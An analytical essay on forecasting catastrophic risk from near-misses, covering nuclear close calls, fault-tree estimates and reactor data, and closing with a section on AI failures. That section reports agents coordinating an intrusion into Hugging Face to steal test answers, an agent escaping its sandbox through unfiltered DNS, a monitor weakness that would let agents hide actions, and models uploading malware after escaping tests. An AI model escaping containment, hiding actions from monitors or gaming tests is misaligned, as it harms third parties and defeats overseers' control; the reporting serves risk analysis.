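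Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues later found that people's response to a hurricane near-miss depends on how it is described. People who thought of an earlier storm as one that did no harm became less likely to protect themselves, but people became more cautious when the description drew attention to how easily the storm could have caused damage.

Nuclear decision-makers have reacted in both ways. Senior American officials in the 1970s took the absence of accidental explosions as a reason to improve old weapons gradually. But *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Kalanyos's study of the 1983 war scare, suggests that experiencing nuclear luck can make leaders more careful. Nye likewise thought the fright of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis had made war less likely the next year. Leaders may learn more from crises than from technical accidents, because a crisis that terrifies a president is much harder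 to mistake for a success than a switch that happened to hold in a crashed bomber.

These experiments cannot show whether Tertrais or Pelopidas is right about any particular incident. But they give a reason to put less weight on officials' confident claims that the system worked, because people also tend to say this after a lucky escape.

### Events that secrecy hides

Everyone in this debate relies on incidents that have become public, and most of those are American. In one list of ten close calls, six were mainly American, three were mainly Soviet or Russian, and one involved both countries. None came from the other seven nuclear powers.

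Part of this imbalance has innocent explanations. The United States and the Soviet Union had most of the world's nuclear weapons, and their large warning systems could produce false alarms. A country that stores its warheads separately from its missiles has fewer ways to launch by mistake. The imbalance also depends on which list of incidents is used. Lewis and colleagues include one British case, one Israeli case and two involving India and Pakistan, but they attribute all four to escalating conflict, so their list still has no technical false alarms from those countries.

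Governments do hide incidents. In February 2009, a British and a French submarine built to carry nuclear missiles collided in the Atlantic. The French defence ministry first said its submarine had hit an underwater object, probably a container, and the British government later withheld all details, citing national security. When a member of parliament asked about earlier accidents, the armed forces minister, Bob Ainsworth, listed 14 collisions, groundings and similar incidents involving British nuclear submarines between 1988 and 2008. There had also been 213 small fires since 1987. The British defence ministry did not hold central records from before 1988.

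*France* (Pelopidas, 2019), a study of how that country controls its nuclear weapons, also finds accidents, close calls and mismanagement that lists of American and Soviet incidents would miss. Lewis and colleagues found no reported case of near-accidental use in China and know even less about North Korea. They warn that the incidents they found might be all there were, or might be "only the visible part of a much larger iceberg".

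Podvig is more confident about the Soviet Union, where he has fairly high confidence that the most serious incidents are known. Hardly any official documents are available, so he relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The known incidents include the loss at sea of three Soviet submarines with 25 nuclear weapons on board, and none of these losses appears in the American list of accidents.

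The political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that a fuller list of close calls would help establish a lower bound on nuclear risk, since the true number is presumably higher than the public one. The number alone is not enough for this, because every hidden incident also ended without a disaster. Suppose an analyst knows of 10 near-misses and no disasters. A common rule for estimating a chance from a few cases, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary disaster and one imaginary escape. With n near-misses and no disasters, it gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next one ends badly. The expected number of disasters from n such events is then

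n/(n + 2), which is 0.83 for n = 10 and 0.98 for n = 100

Discovering 90 more near-misses would raise the estimate by only 18%. The analyst would count more opportunities for disaster, but each would seem less dangerous. Secrecy therefore matters most if the hidden incidents came closer to disaster than the known ones, for example if a crew received a false launch order and began to carry it out.

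Publicity can also make incidents sound worse than they were, because the most dramatic stories attract the most attention and some of the people who tell them have reasons to exaggerate. For example, Boris Yeltsin claimed to have used his nuclear command terminal during the Norwegian rocket alarm. Podvig reports that no disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed this, and some evidence suggests that officials showed him the next day how the terminal worked.

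### Events that would leave nobody to record them

Nobody could ever find a catastrophe in their own past that had killed everyone, even if governments eventually released their secrets. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions look too rare in the historical record, because the people estimating their frequency live on a planet where no such disaster wiped out their ancestors.

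*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) sets out the idea in a simple model. Let P be the probability of a catastrophe in some period, and Q the probability that humans exist afterwards if it happens. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that people who exist today will find the catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In 1,000 possible histories with P at 50% and Q at 10%, the catastrophe happens in 500, and people survive in 50 of those. People also exist in the 500 histories without a catastrophe, so 550 histories contain people. Only 50 of these, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. The true probability of 50% is 5.5 times that frequency. This ratio is the model's overconfidence parameter, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

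*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* raises the same problem with taking reassurance from the Earth's long survival. It avoids the bias by using when planets formed to derive an upper limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, so the Earth's rather late formation suggests that they are rare. We can't correct for the bias in the same way with nuclear war, because we have no similar population of nuclear-armed civilisations to compare with our own.

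Applied to nuclear weapons, the argument would be that eighty years without nuclear war are weak evidence of safety, because anyone alive to look back would see such a past however dangerous the weapons were. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that nobody could observe some histories but denies that this biases risk estimates based on the historical record.

A second example shows how that can be true. Suppose there are 1,000 safe worlds, where the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and 1,000 dangerous ones, where it is 50%. This time nobody survives a catastrophe. People remain in 900 safe worlds and 500 dangerous ones, and all of them see a quiet past. But someone who does not know which kind of world they live in should think it is probably a safe one:

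900 / (900 + 500) ≈ 64%

If everyone survived every catastrophe, a quiet past would still occur in 900 safe worlds and 500 dangerous ones, so the probability of being in a safe world given a quiet past would still be 64%. A quiet past is therefore equally strong evidence of safety whether or not catastrophes kill their observers.

Survival is evidence of a safe world because it was more likely in one. In this example, the fact that people exist raises the probability of a safe world from 50% to 64%. A quiet past then adds no further evidence, because all survivors have one. The mistake is to take survival as given and forget the evidence it already provided. The calculation with 550 histories correctly gives what survivors will see on average if the risk is already known, but a forecaster has to work out the risk from what they see.

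This reply assumes that a person's existence counts as evidence. Some philosophers would object in cases where many inhabited planets face the same risk, because there would be observers somewhere whether the risk was high or low. The objection is much weaker for nuclear weapons, because people were already alive in 1945 and could have predicted whether anyone would be around in 2026. If they had thought extinction likely, human survival would have been an ordinary reason to change their minds.

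The shadow would also be small for most nuclear disasters, even if the original argument were right. If a hydrogen bomb had exploded in North Carolina in 1961, nearly everyone would have survived and learned about it. Even for a nuclear war, if P is 50% and there is a 90% chance that people survive to study it, the overconfidence parameter is only 1.06. Observer selection therefore cannot explain why there have been no accidental nuclear explosions, and it gives no reason to correct the 3.7% ceiling on the yearly rate.

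Survival may not need a special explanation. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects industrial estimates ranging from about 50 to 3,000 near-misses per accident. If one near-miss in 100 led to disaster, the chance of surviving 60 would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. If one in ten did, the chance would be about 0.2%. The industrial ratios come from very different systems and depend on what each industry counts as a near-miss, so they are poor evidence of how often a nuclear false alarm would lead to war.

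## What yearly risk does the accident record imply?

Forecasting disasters from near-misses requires two numbers. The first is the rate of precursors, which are events that form the first part of a known path to disaster. The second is the escalation probability, the chance that a precursor leads to the disaster.

yearly risk = precursors per year × escalation probability

If a warning system gave one serious false alarm a year, and one such alarm in 100 led to a launch, the yearly risk of a launch would be about 1%.

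Engineers like this method because precursors are much more common than disasters. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, illustrates it with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000, when a tyre burst, the pieces ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane came down. Before then, Concorde's tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. An analyst could have used fires on other aircraft to estimate how likely the remaining steps were, and seen the danger before anyone died.

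Nuclear false alarms are harder to analyse this way. There are good records of how often some of them happened, but no leader has ever launched weapons in response to one, and no similar technology provides data for estimating the chance that a leader would.

### A fault tree for false alarms

The most detailed attempt is Barrett and colleagues' 2013 model of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen, and adds the rates of alternative paths when any one would be enough.

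On the main path, a false alarm leads to a threat assessment conference, officers raise it to a missile attack conference, and the president decides to launch. Barrett and colleagues calculate the risk from this path separately for calm periods and crises, and assume that Russia has similar procedures. Their inputs come from the main paper and its supplement, *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* (2013).

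| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conferences a year, per country | 43 to 255 | US counts, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences a year, per country | Zero or two | US counts, 1977–1983 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that a threat assessment conference becomes a missile attack conference | Depends on the number of past alarms | No cases counted |
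| Chance of launch after a missile attack conference, calm period | One in three on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| Chance of launch after a missile attack conference, crisis | One in two on average | No cases |

With average values for the chance and length of a crisis, the two countries spend only about 14 hours a year in one. Yet crises account for roughly half of the modelled risk, partly because signs from one kind of sensor are then enough to give high confidence that an attack is real. Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, traced this to how NORAD weighed evidence. Strategic intelligence counted as much as satellites or radars, and any two of the three were enough.

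Minor alarms also become more dangerous in a crisis if nobody can explain them in time. If explaining one takes y minutes on average, and leaders have w minutes before they must decide, the model gives the chance that it is still unexplained as

e^(−w/y)

The most likely value of y is 3.5 minutes. In a crisis, an American president facing apparent missiles from Russian soil would have about 20 minutes, which leaves 0.3% of alarms unexplained. For missiles from a nearby submarine, the president would have about 3 minutes, which leaves 40% unexplained. Because of this difference, the median risk would fall by about two-thirds if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts.

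Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. The median risk of an inadvertent war was 0.9% a year. The mean was higher, at 2%, because a minority of runs gave very high risks. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold difference.

When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3% and the mean to 1%. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before firing, the Russian part of the risk would be lower still.

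The model's estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out every path to war that does not begin with a warning of attack. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a later paper by Barrett, describes two such paths. In one, a conventional war near Russia crosses a threshold that NATO did not know about. In the other, Russia's "Dead Hand", a system that could launch missiles without orders from national leaders at the time of launch, wrongly registers a nuclear attack.

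### A probability based on no cases

The weakest inputs are the chances that officers raise an alarm to the highest level and that a leader then launches. Barrett and colleagues had almost no cases of either, so they started from a uniform prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n opportunities without the event, Bayes' theorem turns this into

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, which has a mean of 1/(n + 2)

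The model again uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a mean launch probability of one in two with no cases and one in three after one case without a launch. Its figure for calm periods therefore rests on a single observation, that Boris Yeltsin did not launch nuclear weapons in 1995.

The rule gives odd results with so little data. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used his command terminal during the alarm. If Yeltsin never had to decide whether to launch, n falls from one to zero, and the modelled chance of launch rises from one in three to one in two. Learning that the incident was less serious would make leaders seem more likely to launch, because it would remove the only example of restraint.

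Barrett and colleagues treat the same incident as equivalent to a missile attack conference, but they estimate the chance of an alarm reaching that level as though none ever had. If they counted one alarm in n as reaching it, the rule would give 2/(n + 2), about twice their estimate.

A simplified calculation for calm periods shows how much the prior matters. Suppose the two countries together have r serious false alarms a year, and that none reached the highest level in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. The number of past alarms is then 37r, and the yearly risk is

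r × 1/(37r + 2) × 1/3

The US data give an average of 0.86 serious alarms a year per country, so r is about 1.7 and the risk is 0.87% a year. This risk is close to the amount that calm periods add to the mean in the full model. With half as many alarms, the risk would have been only slightly lower, at 0.85%.

The two uses of r nearly cancel, for the same reason that discovering hidden near-misses would barely raise an estimate. When r is large, the formula approaches 1/(3 × 37), which doesn't depend on the number of alarms. Barrett and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect in the full model and traced it to the same cause.

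Preventing false alarms would still reduce the risk. The test changed the assumed number of alarms for the whole period since 1975. If engineers halved the number of future alarms, n would stay the same because the past alarms would still have happened, and the risk on this path would fall by half.

The data are also old. NORAD stopped releasing its counts in the mid-1980s, so Barrett and colleagues had to use the 1977–1983 figures for the following three decades, and for Russia as well. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and overall trends than to any particular output.

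### Ten incidents or sixteen

A simpler approach is to list the close calls and apply the formula directly. Wildeford (2022), in *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, counted ten accidental incidents that had a non-negligible chance of leading to a nuclear exchange. He put the chance of another such incident in the next decade at about 28%, and the chance that a given incident would escalate at about 5%.

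A 28% chance in ten years corresponds to a rate of 0.033 a year, since 1 − e^(−0.33) is 0.28. For escalation, Wildeford used a version of the rule of succession that starts with a chance of about 10%. After ten incidents without a disaster, it gives

1 − (10 + 10)/(10 + 11) = 1/21, or 4.8%

The yearly risk is 0.033 × 0.048, or about 0.16%. Over a decade this comes to 1.6%, which he rounds to 2%.

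Another calculation, made the same year, starts from a list of 16 close calls since 1953 and arrives at about 1.4% a year. It uses Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of a close call in a given year, (16 + 1)/(69 + 2) or 24%, and the chance that a close call leads to a nuclear explosion, 1/18 or 5.6%. Their product is 1.3%. The original gets 1.4% because it uses a slightly higher figure for the chance of escalation.

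| | Ten incidents | Sixteen incidents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year | 0.033 | 0.24 | 7.3 |
| Escalation probability | 4.8% | 5.6% | 1.2 |
| Yearly risk | 0.16% | 1.3% | 8.5 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from how often the forecasters expect an incident. The length of the list only partly explains that difference. Ten incidents between 1945 and 2022 would average 0.13 a year, four times the rate Wildeford used. He expected fewer in future because he found none after 1995 and because better technology should produce fewer false alarms.

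Wildeford's 28% is close to the estimate from the years after 1995 alone. If a forecaster knows only that 27 years have passed without an incident, a common rule gives a chance of 10/(27 + 10), or 27%, that one will occur in the next ten. But two months before Wildeford published, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. If that counts as an incident, the same method gives 47%.

In the comments, one reader thought that China's adoption of launch on warning raised the risk of accidents by at least half. Another thought a 10% starting chance of escalation was rather high, but also wanted an upward correction for the anthropic shadow.

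### Why longer lists give similar answers

Baum and colleagues compiled the largest collection. One of its 60 entries is the Second World War, which leaves 59 events that did not become a nuclear war. They did not calculate a probability from these, but doing so shows what the rule of succession contributes to the estimate. For each list, the yearly risk is the average number of incidents a year multiplied by 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of incidents counted.

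| Incidents | Years | Incidents a year | 1/(n + 2) | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77 | 0.13 | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 69 | 0.23 | 5.6% | 1.3% |
| 59 | 72 | 0.82 | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The longest list has almost six times as many incidents as the shortest, but its estimate is only about a quarter higher. As in the fault tree, this is because an analyst who uses this rule with a historical average will get roughly one divided by the number of years, whatever is on the list. So the agreement between these figures is not evidence that they are right.

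The 1 in that fraction is also a choice, because Laplace's rule adds one imaginary disaster to the record. Another standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, in effect adds half a disaster and half an escape, which would roughly halve the three estimates. Historical research into the incidents can't settle which prior to use.

Evidence about how well the final safeguards work can change the estimate far more. For the 32 weapon accidents on the official American list, Laplace's rule gives a 1/34 chance of a nuclear explosion per accident, or a risk of about 3% a year from 1950 to 1980. If every weapon had met the Walske standard of one in a million per accident, the same number of accidents would have meant a risk of about one in a million a year, roughly 30,000 times lower. The older weapons did not meet that standard, so the true risk in those years was probably between the two figures.

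For false alarms, the equivalent evidence is the historical detail that Tertrais and Pelopidas disagree about. The yearly risk was about 0.08% if one in 1,000 of the incidents on the longest list would have led to war, and about 4% if one in 20 would have. A single escalation probability also makes little sense for a list that mixes faulty computers with wars and diplomatic crises. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* separates them into 12 cases in which leaders used or might have considered using nuclear weapons and 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation.

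### Hellman's 1%

Hellman's best-known estimate covers every route to full-scale nuclear war, so a large part of it concerns crises in which leaders knowingly take risks. His first version, from 2008, considered only a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis. As Baum and colleagues describe it, events that could start such a crisis happen 0.06 times a year, and a third of them do start one. The crisis then has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, which has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly chance of 0.02% to 0.5% that such a crisis leads to full-scale war. The first two figures come from only three historical events, and the last two are judgments.

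Hellman later switched to a simpler argument, which rules out yearly risks that are too high or too low. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he rejected 10% a year because it would leave less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war. He thought 0.1% was too low because it would mean the world could keep its present policies for about 1,000 years before a war. With one major crisis every 66 years, that period would include about 15 crises like the one in 1962, and he thought at least one would probably end in war. That leaves 1% as the nearest power of ten, with a range from about 0.3% to 3%.

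The upper limit is solid because it follows from the years without a nuclear war. The lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and the people who managed it disagreed widely. Kennedy thought the chance of war was at least one in three, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. If each of 15 crises carried the risk Bundy estimated, the chance that at least one would lead to war would be only 14%, and a yearly risk of 0.1% would no longer look too low.

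Hellman has since become more worried. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compared the earlier risk to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and wrote that the war in Ukraine meant pulling the trigger once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, the risk would rise from about 1% a year to 17%. Even at 17% a year, the chance of going three years without a nuclear attack is 58%, so a few such years are only weak evidence against his claim.

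### What experts and forecasters expect

Asking people for their own estimates avoids the need to choose a prior, because they can use everything they know. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. The survey asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year.

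The survey also asked about explosions other than tests before 2030, using the definitions of Barrett and colleagues.

| Explosion before 2030 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Accidental | 1.0% | 0.05% |

The median expert therefore considered each of the two unintended routes at least as likely as a deliberate attack, but the median superforecaster thought a deliberate attack was five times as likely as an inadvertent one. Spread over about six years, their estimates for an inadvertent attack come to 0.2% and 0.02% a year respectively, well below the fault tree's mean of 2%.

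Individual experts disagreed even more. For an accidental explosion, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 10%. The highest quarter of answers were therefore at least 1,000 times higher than the lowest quarter, so the median is a weak summary of what the field knows.

Experts were more pessimistic in 2005, when the median estimate among 79 surveyed specialists in proliferation and national security was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. None occurred, but the estimate implied an 80% chance of no attack. The survey included terrorist attacks, and Barrett and colleagues used it for the part of their model where one country mistakes a terrorist bomb for an attack by the other.

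More recent opinion suggests that crises could become more common. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) reports that 40% of the strategists and foresight experts surveyed in autumn 2025 expected another world war within ten years. If leaders would believe a false alarm only in a crisis, the risk in the fault tree rises roughly in proportion to how often crises happen.

### Checking the rates against the quiet years

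Each yearly rate λ implies a chance of e^(−81λ) of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without the event.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly rate | Chance of 81 years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, mean | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 2% | 20% |
| Sixteen close calls | Nuclear explosion after a close call | 1.4% | 32% |
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war | 1% | 44% |
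| Barrett and colleagues, median | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9% | 48% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median, no launch in calm periods | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.3% | 78% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Inadvertent explosion | 0.2% | 84% |
| Wildeford | Accidental nuclear exchange | 0.16% | 88% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Inadvertent explosion | 0.02% | 99% |

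None of these estimates is above the 3.7% ceiling, so the quiet years do not rule any of them out, but they do favour the lower ones. This record was about four times as likely at Wildeford's rate as at a rate of 2%. That is modest evidence, and someone could still have good enough reasons to believe the higher rate.

Testing the fault tree against all 81 years is too strict, because Barrett and colleagues designed it for the warning systems in place since about 1975. At 2% a year, the chance of no launch in the 51 years since then is 36%. They also used the absence of launches and high-level alarms to estimate their inputs, so checking the result against those years partly counts the same evidence twice.

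The top of their range, 7% a year, fits the record much less well, because it implies about a 3% chance of 51 quiet years. A forecaster who started with their full range and then accounted for the quiet years would therefore reduce the weight on the highest values most, which would bring the mean closer to the median.

### Testing the method on power reactors

Nobody can say which of these estimates is closest, because the event they forecast has never happened. Nuclear power stations offer a test of the method because some of their reactors have melted down. A reactor core keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and it melts if the cooling fails for long enough. Engineers count operating experience in reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

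In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators made much the same mistake. That reactor was close to full power, and about half its core melted.

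In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to identify events like the one at Davis-Besse.

1. Power companies report equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns to the Commission.
2. Analysts enter each serious event into a computer model of the plant, marking the parts that failed.
3. They calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and let the core be damaged.
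4. If that chance is at least one in a million, they record the event as a precursor. At one in 1,000 or more, they call it significant.

In 2002, inspectors at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of core damage at about six in 1,000.

Adding up these chances and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives an estimated rate of core damage. The formula is the same as for false alarms, except that each event gets its own escalation probability. Analysts can calculate these probabilities because pumps, valves and backup generators have run and failed thousands of times, whereas nobody has comparable records of how presidents act when they believe missiles are on their way.

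Two early American estimates differed greatly. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 built fault trees from component failure rates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first precursor study, published in 1982, used events at American plants from 1969 to 1979.

| | Core damage per reactor-year | Number in 20,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Fault trees, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 |
| Precursor study, 1982 | 1.7 to 4.5 in 1,000 | 34 to 90 |
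| Observed worldwide | About 1 in 4,000 | 5 reactors, in 3 accidents |

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The five meltdowns in the table include one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Including some partial meltdowns at early reactors would raise the count. Going by this record, the fault-tree estimates of risk were too low by a factor of three to five, and the precursor study's estimate was too high by a factor of at least seven.

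Both verdicts are less clear than they look. If the true rate had been one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, there would still have been about an 8% chance of three or more. Chernobyl's Soviet design was also very different from the two American plants examined in the 1975 study. Fukushima is stronger evidence against the method, because a single tsunami flooded the backup power for several reactors at once. Engineers can easily leave out shared failures of this kind when they multiply the failure rates of separate parts.

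The plants in the precursor study later changed. After Three Mile Island, the American industry improved its control rooms, its training and the way plants shared warnings. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the 1982 rates, they would have had at least seven cases of core damage in that time, but they have had none. Some of this difference may be error in the original estimate, and some is probably real improvement. The programme counted precursors in order to get the faults fixed, and such a count predicts future accidents only if the faults remain.

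Careful analysts had data on thousands of tested components and a regulator that received regular reports, yet their estimates of the worldwide rate were still too high or too low by factors of three to more than ten. Estimates for nuclear false alarms rest on much less evidence, so they are unlikely to be more accurate. If the fault tree's median is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the risk could be anywhere from 0.09% to 9% a year, though the quiet years make the upper part of that range unlikely.

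Hellman put the chance of catastrophic failure at a modern nuclear plant below one in a million a year, and calculated that living under nuclear deterrence was as risky as living among 200 to 5,000 such plants. His figure for plants is a prediction, and the rate in the accident record is higher. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactive material, which makes two such accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 10,000. At that rate, the risk from deterrence would equal that of living among 2 to 50 plants. Modern designs may well be safer than the older ones in this record, but they have not run long enough to confirm a rate of one in a million a year.

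### Are reactors the closer comparison?

Reactors are arguably a better base rate than weapons for failures that nobody chooses. Companies run reactors continuously to sell electricity, not to threaten an enemy, so deterrence doesn't explain why accidents do or don't happen. A meltdown can also happen without a leader's decision, whereas a false alarm causes a war only if somebody orders a launch.

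Reactor meltdowns also provide better statistics than nuclear false alarms. Meltdowns have happened, so their rate can be estimated from real disasters. The rate is also per reactor, so a forecaster can adjust it as the number of reactors grows. With about 440 reactors in operation, one accident in 6,700 reactor-years means about one every 15 years worldwide, and doubling the number of reactors would double the frequency. A yearly figure for nuclear false alarms cannot be scaled up this way, because it describes two countries' warning systems as a whole.

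The case for using weapons incidents as the base rate is that a false alarm could have started a war that killed hundreds of millions of people. Reactor accidents have been far less deadly, and the amount of radioactive material in a plant limits how bad they can get. A well-measured rate of meltdowns is good evidence about how often a complex machine fails despite its safeguards, but a forecaster would still have to guess how often such a failure would become a global catastrophe.

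## Which AI failures has nobody chosen, and what record do they have?

AI systems can fail in several ways, and people choose different parts of what happens in each. But the case for forecasting from nuclear accidents starts from the premise that nobody chooses the AI failures being forecast.

### Who chooses what

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to order its drugs. An employee could use it to order opioids and sell them, which is misuse. A software fault could delete a week of orders, which is a malfunction. The system could wrongly report that a drug is safe for children, and a doctor could believe the report and prescribe the drug. A system told to prevent shortages could learn to hide them from the staff instead, which is a misaligned action. Or the systems at a hundred hospitals could all order extra because of a rumoured shortage, and together cause a real one.

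| Failure | What people choose | Closest nuclear route |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone chooses the harm | Deliberate attack, or unauthorised use if an insider acts against the owner |
| Malfunction | Nobody chooses the harm or the event that causes it | Accidental detonation or launch |
| Acting on false output | Someone chooses the action but is wrong about the facts | Inadvertent war |
| Misaligned action | No person chooses the action, which the system selects while pursuing a goal | None |
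| Interaction of many systems or firms | Each party chooses its own part, and nobody chooses the total | None |

Misuse doesn't fit the premise because somebody wants the harm. The other four types do, though people make more of the choices in some than in others. Real cases also mix these types. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a review of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category.

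A misaligned action has no nuclear counterpart because a weapon does not pursue anything. At Goldsboro one switch kept the firing signal from the detonators, and nothing in the bomb looked for another way to reach them. An AI system that is trying to finish a task may well look for another way. Suppose there are 100 possible ways out of a test environment, and each has an independent 1% chance of being open by mistake. A fault that tests one of them at random gets through 1% of the time. A system that tries them all gets through with probability

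1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Unauthorised use of nuclear weapons is the closest parallel to a misaligned AI, since an insider also looks for ways around a lock. But armed forces can screen insiders, threaten them with prison and use long experience of other people to guess their motives. Developers have much less experience of how newly trained models behave.

Harm from the interaction of systems that each work as designed has only a partial counterpart in the nuclear record. In 1980 journalists asked whether American and Soviet alerts could set each other off. That would have been a step towards inadvertent war, but somebody would still have had to order the launch.

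### Choosing a risk without choosing the harm

Critics object that dividing failures into accidents and misuse leaves out developers who knowingly accept a risk. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target that company. But OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to test the full extent of the risk.

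Two months later Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed" (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A company that believes this and keeps developing more capable models knows it is running a risk.

Defenders of the division can reply that choosing a risk is different from choosing a harm. One test is whether the people responsible would have stopped the event if they had known it was coming. OpenAI would presumably have stopped its test, whereas a criminal who uses an AI system to steal would have carried on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly lists corporate indifference, in which companies accept known risks for profit, as something that makes every category of risk worse rather than as a category of its own.

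This reply gets weaker as the odds of harm rise. A developer that expects nine tests out of ten to end in disaster and goes ahead can hardly call the result an accident. At lower odds, a narrower version of the premise still holds, that nobody chooses the harm itself. This still matters for forecasting, because the rate of failures then depends partly on how much risk developers decide to accept, and they can change that decision.

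### Escapes from testing in 2026

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were working as agents, which carry out many steps on their own. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board they could use to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack. They were trying to steal the answers to their cybersecurity test. Fried and Sabin report that the agents gained internet access, exploited software flaws and reached a limited amount of private data.

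Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test, according to KQED, a public broadcaster. For OpenAI, this was luck in the sense used for the nuclear near-misses, because the outcome depended on something outside its safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the most severe the company had seen.

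OpenAI's monitoring worked better on 20 September. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, describes an agent that was looking up information in a closed training environment. Besides using the search tool it had been given, the agent tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then found that the environment did not properly filter DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses, and used this gap to reach a public chatbot. It did so even though OpenAI's training already penalised such escapes.

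An automatic alarm went off within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later and stepped in. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

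During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. The quick alarm in September is therefore only limited reassurance, because OpenAI can measure its response time only for escapes that its monitors catch.

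Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed more than 141,000 past cybersecurity test runs for cases in which models had escaped and found three, according to 北京商报. An outside testing partner's network had not been properly closed off. The models scanned public internet addresses, reached real servers and uploaded malicious software to a public library of code. The two affected companies did not know until Anthropic told them.

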